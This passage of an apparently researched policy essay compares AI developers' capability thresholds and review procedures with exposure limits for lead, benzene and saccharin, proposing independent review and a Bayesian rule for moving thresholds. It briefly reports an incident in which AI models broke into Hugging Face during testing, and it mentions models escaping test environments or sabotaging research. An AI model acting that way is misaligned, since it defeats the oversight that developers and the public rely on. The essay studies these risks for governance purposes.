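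In July, Anthropic considered another case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose an index of capability normally rises by 10 points a year. Better chips and data become harder to obtain, so human researchers alone would now achieve only 5 points, but AI tools double this and keep progress at 10. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might well continue at the same pace. The decision makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, but less so if the worry is that people are losing oversight of research, since half the progress in the example depends on AI.

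Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Four months later, it declared the threshold met, even with the narrower wording.

### Marginal risk and the collective-action argument

All three companies let competition affect how strictly they apply their policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted this provision. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has warned since February 2025 that it may not follow its protocols if other developers do not adopt similar ones.

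Anthropic's policy lets the company justify a decision partly by marginal risk. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose a significant absolute risk.

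Marginal risk is worth considering because withholding a model prevents few attacks if anyone can already download another that helps attackers just as much. Withholding it also deprives legitimate users of the model.

In 2025 Alaga and Chen argued that such clauses can normalise rising risk. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, and each model adds 10% to the existing risk, the most the rule allows. After eight releases, the total risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ = 2.14), and after 25 it is almost eleven times the original level, even though every company has followed the rule. A fixed baseline prevents this. For example, a rule that no release may take the risk more than 50% above its original level would block the fifth release, which would bring the increase to 61%. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline.

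The companies reply that no developer can solve this problem alone. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

This reply explains why one company cannot bring the total risk down, but it does not make the total acceptable, so Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk matters. The reply is also much weaker for some dangers than for others. One company's restraint may do little to prevent cyberattacks, because an attacker can switch to a rival's model. Restraint can do more when the danger is that the company's own model will break out of a test environment or sabotage its research. If OpenAI had paused the work that led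 to the Hugging Face incident, that incident would not have happened, whatever other companies were doing.

OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence that a leading company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. Slowing down for a year would be much harder, so the episode is little evidence of whether a company could keep Anthropic's original promise if safeguards took that long to build. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. According to Axios, it said that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. The leading companies instead signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing new models. By the end of November, Altman and Brockman were calling for shared limits that would apply to every developer.

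### The direction of change compared with exposure limits

AI companies have both tightened and loosened their thresholds, whereas almost every change to the limits for lead, benzene and radiation lowered them. In the table, five changes tightened a policy and six loosened one, though adding a threshold for manipulation counts the same as withdrawing a promise to pause.

Regulators and AI companies differ even more in their reasons for changing thresholds than in the direction of the changes. Regulators usually lowered exposure limits after researchers found harm in people exposed at legal levels, or revised their estimates of the harm. The companies added thresholds mostly for dangers they expected, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. When they loosened their policies, they sometimes argued that an ability was less dangerous than they had assumed. More often, they argued that a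 test was too imprecise, a phrase was badly worded or a safeguard could not be achieved.

Feasibility also shaped the American benzene limit, but OSHA's limit applied to every employer in the industries it covered, so a careful factory did not lose business to domestic rivals that could legally ignore it. Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, which can lose customers by choosing a stricter threshold and can change the threshold on its own.

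Changes to AI thresholds are also harder to see. A limit of 1 ppm is obviously stricter than one of 10 ppm, but a reader has to compare two documents to notice that "functionally substitute" is more demanding than "significantly help". Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up copies of most revisions, but it lists none for its February 2026 rewrite, where one would have been most useful.

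OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is the case most like lead. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had done damage without reaching OpenAI's highest threshold. OpenAI then required its new monitoring whenever it trained or tested a model with tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High.

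## When a threshold should be reopened, and who should decide

OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons after many models had arguably met the old one. Each company decided whether and when to reopen the question, and what the answer should be. US law sets a deadline for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air standards, but none for OSHA to review its workplace limits. Yet both agencies left old limits in force for decades.

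### Thirty years with one limit for lead in air

The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires EPA to limit common air pollutants to levels that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". Since 1977 the agency has had to review each limit at least every five years, with advice from an independent committee of seven people, including a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. If EPA departs from the committee's advice, it must explain why.

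The new duty had some effect at first. By 1981, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NAAQS for Lead and Ozone*, EPA had revised its ozone standard, proposed a change for carbon monoxide and started work on several others. The ozone revision raised the limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, so a compulsory review doesn't always make a limit stricter.

EPA had not wanted an air standard for lead at all. It planned to rely on unleaded petrol and controls on some industrial plants, as EPA recounts in its 1978 rule, until the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1975 and won. The agency then calculated a limit in four steps:

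1. No child should have more than 30 µg/dL of lead in their blood, which was the CDC's level at the time.
2. Children differ, so the average must be about 15 µg/dL for 99.5% of them to stay below 30.
3. Food, paint and other sources besides air account for about 12 µg/dL, which leaves 3 for air.
4. Each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds about 2 µg/dL to a child's blood, so the limit is 3/2 = 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre.

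The Lead Industries Association argued that EPA should have considered cost and feasibility, and that the agency could protect children only from clearly harmful effects, not from early changes in the blood. In *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Lead Indus. Ass'n v. EPA* (1980), notes that the court left both the threshold for harm and the margin of safety to the head of EPA. The judges reasoned that a margin of safety would be pointless if the agency had to wait for proof of harm before acting. The court also let EPA be cautious at several steps of its calculation instead of dividing by one safety factor at the end.

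Five days later, the Supreme Court ruled in the benzene case that OSHA had to show a "significant risk" before lowering a limit. EPA therefore had much stronger legal grounds than OSHA for revising its limits, but it kept the lead standard at 1.5 for thirty years.

The agency's own calculation showed much earlier that 1.5 was too high. In 1985 the CDC lowered its level from 30 to 25 µg/dL. Using 25 in the first step and changing nothing else gives an average of 12.5, which leaves only 0.5 for air and lowers the limit to 0.25, a sixth of the standard. In 1991 the CDC lowered its level to 10, which required an average of 5, less than the 12 that EPA had attributed to sources other than air. Children were absorbing less lead from those sources by then, so a proper review would have given a less extreme answer, but the old calculation could no longer justify 1.5.

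EPA's staff reviewed the evidence and in 1990 suggested considering limits as low as 0.5, but the agency proposed no change. This was partly excusable because removing lead from petrol had already cut lead in the air by more than 90%, and the standard now mattered mainly near smelters and similar plants. In 2004 the Missouri Coalition for the Environment, whose concerns included a large smelter in the town of Herculaneum, sued EPA over the missed reviews, and a court imposed a timetable. In 2008 EPA cut the limit tenfold to 0.15, below the maximum of 0.2 that its advisory committee had recommended.

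By 2008 the agency should have completed at least five reviews. When it missed a deadline, the only consequence was that the old limit stayed in force, so delay favored people who wanted to keep that limit. Those who wanted a review needed the money and patience to sue.

### Workplace limits that nobody could update

In 1971 OSHA adopted several hundred workplace limits at once, many of them from ACGIH's guidelines for 1968. Congress had given it two years to adopt existing standards without holding the usual hearings or proving that each limit was right.

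OSHA tried to update its exposure limits together in 1989. It considered 428 substances, tightened the limits for 212, added limits for 164 and left 52 unchanged. It expected the new limits to prevent nearly 700 deaths a year at a cost of about $790 million, or roughly $1.1 million per death prevented. Even without counting the illnesses prevented, that is less than the lowest estimate for the 1978 benzene rule.

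Industry groups sued over limits they thought too strict, and unions sued over limits they thought too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, including limits that nobody had challenged, and the 1971 limits returned. The court held that OSHA had to show a significant risk, and a feasible way of reducing it, for each substance separately. This objection was reasonable for some of the new limits, since OSHA had often applied safety factors without explaining why it chose them. But the ruling also meant that OSHA needed detailed proof to correct any of the 1971 limits, even though it had adopted them with hardly any proof.

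The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2012 that OSHA had issued 58 major standards of all kinds in thirty years, taking more than seven years on average for each. At two a year, revising 400 limits would take two centuries. OSHA said in 2014 that about 95% of its limits had not changed since 1971.

AI policies can avoid this problem because they have few enough thresholds for a reviewer to examine each one separately. Anthropic has four, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has six. But developers could still repeat OSHA's larger mistake by keeping a threshold that began as a guess until somebody proves it wrong.

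### What the law requires of AI developers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and develop the largest models to publish a policy explaining how they set capability thresholds and what would prompt them to update the policy. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

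The law does not require a company's thresholds to be in the right place. A California Legislature analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company that breaks its own policy can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company covered. But the company can raise a threshold, publish a reason, and then be held only to the higher one. From 2027 a state department will advise each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but those definitions determine which companies the law covers, not which abilities count as dangerous.

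New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same yearly review and 30-day rule. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator. The office can make further rules and, from 2028, must report each year on any changes the law needs.

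New York's disclosure requirement is a useful model for thresholds. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The statement lists only owners, addresses and contacts, but the requirement shows that a legislature can make permission to operate depend on regular renewal.

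Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside audits but left them out of the final laws. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York law also omits the audits that earlier drafts included.

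The European Union's rules are more detailed about when to reopen a policy. Developers can comply with part of the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most capable models. Developers who sign up must reassess their safety policy every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their compliance with it, "has been or will be materially undermined". They must also estimate when their models will pass the next level of risk, so a regulator can check whether safeguards will be ready in time. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

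The code also requires each developer to define at least one level of risk that its model has not yet reached, as METR points out. OpenAI therefore needs to add a level above the highest cyber level in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, because that level has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, requires itself to define a more advanced threshold whenever a model reaches an existing one.

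### What the companies require of themselves

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

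OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* and determines which are required. Board committees see the material changes. The table compares these arrangements with those for air quality and workplace standards.

| Rule | Regular review | Early review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air standards | Every 5 years | If EPA chooses | EPA, with outside advice |
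| US workplace limits | None | If OSHA chooses | OSHA |
| California and New York | Every year | By the developer's own criteria | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Every 12 months | If the policy may be "materially undermined" | The developer |
| Anthropic | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months | Risk analysis of a much more capable model | The board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI | Every 12 months | Changes in law, capability or safeguards, and incidents | The company, with board oversight |
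| Microsoft | Every 6 months | – | Its chief responsible AI officer |

None of the AI rules lets an outsider decide that a threshold must change. Anthropic recommends a different arrangement in its policy, in which third parties would govern all the leading developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate.

### A procedure for reopening a threshold

A legislature could combine the best parts of these rules, and a group of developers could do so by agreement:

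1. Every threshold has a review date no more than six months away.
2. Certain named events bring the review forward.
3. The developer writes down beforehand what evidence would lower or raise the threshold.
4. A body that does not sell AI models carries out the review.
5. The body publishes its decision and reasons.
6. If the date passes without a review, models below the threshold lose their exemption from stronger safeguards.

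The right interval between reviews depends on how quickly models change. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, it would grow threefold between reviews six months apart and about 59,000-fold between reviews five years apart. Anthropic's old rule required new tests after fourfold growth, which would take between seven and eight months. But reviewing more often can take time away from improving the tests, as Anthropic found when it required some tests every three months.

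The events named as triggers for a review should be ones an outsider can recognise. OpenAI's list of reasons for an early assessment includes "changes in frontier model capabilities", which happen too often to single out any particular moment. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would be a clearer trigger, since it involved models that had not reached the highest threshold. A review should also follow when every leading model passes the test behind a threshold, or when a number used to calculate the threshold changes. Under that last rule, the CDC's 1985 decision would have reopened the air standard for lead at once. METR's (2025) template for safety policies, which is based on the EU code, has a separate heading for such triggers.

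OpenAI already does part of the third step. When it accepts a model's risks, it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If it published those conditions, others could tell when one had been met. For example, a developer might write that it will reopen its biology threshold if novices using a model complete a certain laboratory task significantly more often than novices without one. The developer should also name results that would favour a higher threshold. Listing these results in advance makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient study for reasons thought up afterwards. Lanphear and colleagues could answer one of Ernhart's objections partly because they had agreed beforehand how to choose their measure of blood lead.

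### Who should carry out the review

EPA's scientific committee is a good starting point for designing an AI review body, because its members don't profit from the pollution and the agency must explain any departure from their advice. But EPA appoints the members, and in January 2025 it dismissed all of them. An AI review body would need members with fixed terms whom neither AI companies nor a new government could easily remove.

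Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules would help in choosing outside reviewers. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved must not have relatives or partners there. The company also wants to avoid reviewers whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. However, Anthropic picks the reviewers itself, subject to the trust's approval, and they can comment on its decisions but not change them. New York has a better way to pay for independent work, which is to charge all large developers a share of its office's costs, so no company can punish an unwelcome finding by hiring someone else.

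A developer should be free to tighten a threshold immediately, without the body's approval, as OpenAI did in effect when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Raising a threshold should require the body's consent, because a company that has to apply unnecessary safeguards will notice and complain, whereas the people endangered by a threshold that is too high may never hear about it.

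The body must still take requests to raise a threshold seriously. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, though they had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies. If the Commission never raised the threshold, it would spend much of its time on models far from the frontier.

When the body publishes its reasons for changing a threshold, it should also list the models whose status changes. For example, such a list in May 2026 would have shown which of Anthropic's models met the old wording on novel weapons but not the new wording.

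When a threshold expires before its review is finished, the exemption for models that test below it should expire too. Until the review was finished, any new model would need the safeguards for the next level up, even if it tested below the threshold. The developer would then have a strong reason to hand over its evidence on time. If a workplace limit simply expired, by contrast, there would be no limit, and employers would gain from every delay. A developer that had met its own deadline could keep the old threshold for another 90 days, so that it did not suffer because the reviewers were slow. Such delays are a real possibility. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the New York office's first full-time appointment only in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect.

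### The objection that movable thresholds bind nobody

A company that can revise its thresholds can raise one whenever a model is about to cross it, in which case the threshold never constrains the company. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause gives this objection to revisable thresholds some force, and might lead someone to prefer a fixed threshold, even a badly placed one.

A threshold is binding when the company it restricts cannot change it alone or at the moment it becomes inconvenient. Air standards can be revised, for example, but they still bind a smelter because its owner cannot revise them. Forbidding revision would not ensure this, because a company can reinterpret a vague threshold without changing its wording.

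Requiring outside consent deals with the first part of this problem. For the second, a higher threshold should apply only to models whose training starts after the change. Suppose a company finishes a model in March that crosses a threshold, and in April it asks for a higher one. Even if the reviewers agree, the March model must keep the stronger safeguards. This lets the company correct a threshold that was set too low without loosening the safeguards on the model it wants to sell now.

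This rule would sometimes require a company to apply safeguards to a harmless model, but the burden would often be small. When Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication in October 2024, it had not yet had to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to any model, so delaying the change would have imposed almost no burden. If the safeguards were very expensive and the error obvious, the reviewers could grant an exception and publish their reasons.

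A company could still abandon a voluntary policy. A law can prevent that, but only if the penalties matter to the company. Governments can also weaken their own rules. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed repealing the "adequate margin of safety" provision (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981). The provision survived because only Congress could repeal it, and Congress did not. A review procedure in a statute would be similarly hard to remove, while the thresholds could change twice a year.

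### The objection that outsiders know too little

EPA's advisers could read published studies of lead, but much of the evidence about an AI model exists only inside the company that sells it, including the results of unpublished tests and records of how staff use unreleased models. California lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish and exempts their reports on the risks of internal use from its public records law.

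Governments also have few people who could interpret the evidence. The experts who led the work on the EU code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They wrote that following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" because the unit's employees were so busy with urgent deadlines.

Independent evaluators' access improved in late 2026. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays.

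METR had already used this kind of access to calculate, from the private version of Anthropic's August report, that the company's figures were only just below the threshold for automated research, which a reader of the public report could not have known.

The companies still choose these evaluators and can end the arrangements. They also face little consequence now for withholding evidence. Under the proposed procedure, a developer that withheld evidence could not complete its review, and its new models would lose their exemption from stronger safeguards.

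Outsiders also have information that a single developer lacks. Intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to build weapons, and a body that reads every developer's reports can notice when two companies draw opposite conclusions from similar results. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so only a few reviewers should probably see the most sensitive details, such as how to get around a safeguard.

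## How far new evidence should move a threshold

Reviewers must decide whether new evidence is strong enough to change the threshold. Lowering it when the models below it are harmless makes developers pay for needless safeguards, while leaving it alone when those models are dangerous allows harm that safeguards would have prevented.

### A rule for tightening

Let C be the cost of needless safeguards, L the loss from missing safeguards, and p the probability that models just below the threshold are dangerous. Lowering the threshold wastes C with probability 1 − p, and leaving it alone loses L with probability p. Reviewers should therefore lower it when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

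p > C / (C + L)

If the loss from missing safeguards (L) would be four times the loss from needless ones, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The reviewers should then tighten the threshold if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20%, even if it is probably not real. L is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus the burden they would have imposed.

Doctors have had this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above.

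Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting when doctors define a disease by the event they want to prevent. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake by calling a model dangerous only if it will lead to an attack, and then reducing L because attacks are rare. In such cases, the reviewer should compare the expected harm with the cost of the safeguards divided by the share of harm they prevent, as in the earlier example of the $90 million monitoring system.

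### What one study should change

Suppose the reviewers start with a 10% probability of danger. Researchers then run a study with a 30% chance of detecting the danger if it is real (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. A positive result is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so it raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. That is well above the 20% cut-off, so the reviewers should lower the threshold if the result is positive.

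A null result from the same study changes the estimate much less. It would occur 70% of the time if the danger were real and 95% of the time if it were not, so the probability that the danger is real falls only to about 7.6%. If the study had 90% power, a null result would lower the probability to about 1.2%. It would take seven or eight null results from the weaker kind of study to lower it that far, even if the studies' errors were independent. If every tester used the same poor elicitation methods, the later null results would add almost nothing to the first.

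| Probability before the study | After a positive result, 30% power | After a null result, 30% power | After a null result, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 72% | 24% | 4.3% |

Good evidence can settle whether to tighten a threshold even if reviewers never agree on a starting probability. Reviewers who start at 2% and 30% will disagree after one positive result from the weak study, because only the second reviewer's estimate is above the cut-off. After two independent positive results, their estimates reach 42% and 94%, and both should tighten the threshold. After a null result from the strong study, both should leave it unchanged.

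The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 36% power to detect a doubling of novices' odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. If a doubling would be dangerous, the trial's null result should lower a 10% probability that models give novices a dangerous amount of help to about 7%. If only a tripling would be dangerous, the probability should fall to about 3%. These figures use only the fact that the result was not significant. The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than the lack of significance alone.

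Reviewers can decide how far to move a threshold by applying the rule to one level of capability at a time. Suppose the threshold is set at models that complete half of a set of attack tasks. The reviewers think models that complete 40% of the tasks have a 10% chance of being dangerous, and models that complete 30% have a 3% chance. A study then finds evidence of danger in the stronger group, which raises that group's chance of being dangerous to 40%. If the study also doubles the odds for the weaker group, its chance rises only to about 6%. The threshold should therefore fall to 40% of the tasks and no further.

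Jackson and colleagues criticise AI cyber thresholds for treating models as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. They propose *Bayesian networks* instead, which can combine different forms of evidence. In such a network, the probabilities for each uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written phishing emails, depend on the quantities that influence it. New evidence about one quantity changes the estimates for the others. Analysts can treat an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations. For example, an estimate of 10% with the weight of 20 observations counts as 2 successes in 20. If attackers then succeed in 4 of 10 real tests, the estimate becomes 6 in 30, or 20%. Somebody still has to choose the weight, but others can see and dispute it.

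### When the loss could be catastrophic

The rule is much less useful when L is enormous and nobody knows how large it is. If L could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 times C, the cut-off could be anywhere from 9% to 0.01%. To lower a probability from 10% to below 0.01%, reviewers would need a null result from a study with more than 99.9% power, and no trial of AI has power close to that.

Reviewers cannot check their estimates for biological attacks against experience, because there have been almost no sophisticated attempts, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Careful interviews with experts can make the estimates more consistent, but only real attacks could show whether the estimates are right.

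If L is large enough, the rule requires the strictest safeguards for every model, even one that can barely write a paragraph, because no test could lower the probability enough. That cannot be right, partly because needless safeguards can also do serious harm, such as delaying a medicine or stopping a hospital from finding a flaw in its software.

Reviewers can still use the formula in reverse. A company that leaves a threshold alone despite a 5% chance of danger is acting as if L were less than 19 times C. That is very hard to defend if the danger is a pandemic and the safeguard is a cheap filter, even if nobody can say whether L is a thousand or a million times C. If the safeguard would end a line of medical research, the answer is much less clear, and the company needs a stated risk tolerance to explain its choice.

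### Whether loosening should need stronger evidence

The rule sets the cut-off at 20% instead of 50% because missing a danger is usually worse than adding a needless safeguard. Using the same reason to require stronger evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening it would count that difference twice.

The rule also keeps reviewers from loosening a threshold because of weak evidence. Suppose a positive study has raised the probability from 10% to 40%, and the reviewers have tightened the threshold. If a later study with 30% power finds no effect, the probability falls only to 33%, so the tighter threshold should stay. If that study had 90% power, the probability would fall to 6.6%, and the reviewers should loosen the threshold again.

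One better reason for some extra caution is that a developer that wants a looser threshold often controls the evidence. If the danger is real and the developer runs five studies with 90% power, there is a 41% chance that at least one will find nothing, and the developer can publish only that one. Reviewers who know this should lower a 10% probability of danger to 4.4%, not to 1.2% as they would if only one study had been run. If they don't know how many studies the developer ran, they cannot do this calculation. Registering studies in advance would solve this problem more directly than a higher standard of proof.

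Frequent changes are also expensive. If reviewers tightened a threshold at 21% and loosened it at 19%, developers would keep building safeguards and taking them down. The reviewers could instead tighten above 20% and loosen only below 10%. The strong null result in the example would still be enough to loosen the threshold.

A developer's own interests matter more than either of these problems. When L is 4C, safeguards that cost C prevent harm of 5C. If all of that harm falls on others and the developer counts only half of it, L falls to 1.5C and the developer's cut-off rises from 20% to 40%. If the developer counts only a tenth, the safeguards will not seem worth their cost even when the danger is certain. Stronger evidence would not correct this, which is a reason for an independent body to make the decision.

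### Saccharin and the evidence for relaxing a rule

The sweetener saccharin is a good example of a justified relaxation. In the 1970s, researchers found that the more saccharin male rats had in their food, the more likely they were to develop bladder tumours. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required warning labels instead. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen".

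The rats had eaten far more saccharin than people do because high doses make a small danger visible. Regulation's *Saccharin and Human Risk* (1979) explained that in a typical test at doses like those people consume, the smallest detectable effect would be one animal in a hundred. The same rate among 200 million Americans would mean 2 million cases of cancer. But high doses can also cause harm in ways that ordinary doses do not.

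According to the National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fifteenth Edition*, large amounts of sodium saccharin caused tumours in rats only under particular urinary conditions, including low acidity and the formation of crystals. Under these conditions, the bladder lining suffered damage and its cells multiplied in response. Human urine is different enough that researchers would not expect the same process in people. Studies of people also found no clear link with bladder cancer, even among diabetics, who presumably consume more sweetener.

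The World Health Organization's cancer agency changed its classification of saccharin in 1999 because of this difference between species, according to OEHHA, California's environmental health agency. The National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens in 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens* reports that the director of the institute that issued the list still called the original listing "a prudent, protective step". He could reasonably defend both decisions because the evidence had changed.

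The tumours had been evidence of danger because they seemed more likely if saccharin also caused cancer in people. Once researchers understood the mechanism, the tumours were about equally likely whether or not it did. In the earlier example, this would reduce the factor of 6 to 1 and return the probability from 40% to 10%, even before counting the studies of people. An AI developer could make a similar case if it discovered that a model had passed a cyberattack test only because the answers were in its training data, but a few more failed attempts would make a much weaker case.

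The decision to delist saccharin was disputed. In 1997 the programme's own scientific board voted 4–3 against removing it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* cited cancers in the lungs, ovaries and other organs of animals, which the explanation for bladder tumours does not cover. The National Toxicology Program judged the evidence from mice inconsistent and some of the studies flawed. It conceded that it could not rule out a small risk to some groups, such as heavy users, but a regulator that waited for certainty would never relax a restriction.

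Relaxing a threshold can also take too long. The EPA listed saccharin as a hazardous waste in 1980. KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010) reports that companies asked for its removal in 2003, three years after the National Toxicology Program reversed its position on saccharin. The EPA took another seven years to agree.

### Whether lead, benzene and radiation are typical

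Lead, benzene and radiation may be famous partly because regulators kept lowering their exposure limits. If so, they are weak evidence of how often limits are too high, and reviewers who relied on them would start by overestimating the probability of danger.

The first volume of a European series on early warnings contained only missed dangers. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. To find such examples for a later chapter in the series, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation.

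They found that about a third of the 88 cases were real risks and the evidence on another third was unsettled. In others, no regulator had acted. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: saccharin, limits on food irradiation, the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn for fear of a crop disease.

That count is probably too low. To qualify, a case needed at least "high confidence" that the danger was not real. One objection, in an article from Cambridge Network, is that this was the researchers' subjective judgement. The definition also excludes limits that are much too strict for a real danger. For example, EPA's decision to raise its ozone limit would not count, because ozone does harm people. Overly strict limits are also hard to detect, since few people remain exposed to the higher doses researchers would need to study.

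Even if every unsettled case turned out to be a false alarm, false alarms would make up fewer than four in ten of the cases critics themselves chose. This is good evidence that critics exaggerate how common false alarms are. It does not show what share of all limits are too high, because Hansen and Tickner did not sample limits at random.

Reviewers should therefore base their starting probability that a threshold is too lenient on how that threshold was set, not on a general tendency for limits to fall. The CDC's blood lead level of 10 µg/dL was close to the lowest exposure at which studies of the time could show harm, so better studies had a good chance of finding harm below it. A threshold that includes a large safety factor, or that began as a guess about what a model might do, could just as easily be too strict.

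### Models that nobody can recall

Reviewers can usually correct a mistake at the next review, but not if the developer has published the model's weights. As AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can recall it. Adopting a stricter threshold later doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

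The loss from treating a dangerous model as safe, L, is larger when the developer can't add safeguards later. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 million of harm a month beyond the cost of preventing it, while needless safeguards would cost $30 million. A company that runs the model on its own servers might notice the harm and add safeguards after three months. L is then $30 million, and safeguards are worth adding from the start if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 50%. If the weights are public and people use the model for three years, L is $360 million and the cut-off falls to 7.7%. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence of safety to publish weights than to offer the same model through its servers.

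A developer's safeguards also keep a capability out of reach only until another developer publishes the weights of a model that has it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model crosses a cyber threshold, defenders may have only about half a year to prepare for a similar model without safeguards.

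### A buffer for delay

Models also improve while testers, reviewers and engineers do their work. A buffer keeps the trigger far enough below the dangerous level that the safeguards are ready in time. If capability doubles every T months, it doubles D/T times during a delay of D months, so

buffer = 2^(D/T)

Suppose reviews are six months apart and safeguards take another two months to build, for a total delay of eight months. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles twice in that time, so the buffer is a factor of 4.

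For example, suppose models become dangerous when they can carry out attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and the length of attack they can carry out quadruples in the time it takes to put safeguards in place. The trigger should then be at 10 hours. If a model just misses it, its successors will be approaching 40 hours when the safeguards are in place. If the trigger were at 40 hours, a model at 39 would pass, and its successors could reach 156 hours before the safeguards were in place.

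The best-known measure of this kind is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports four months. The size of the buffer depends heavily on which doubling time is used.

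| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

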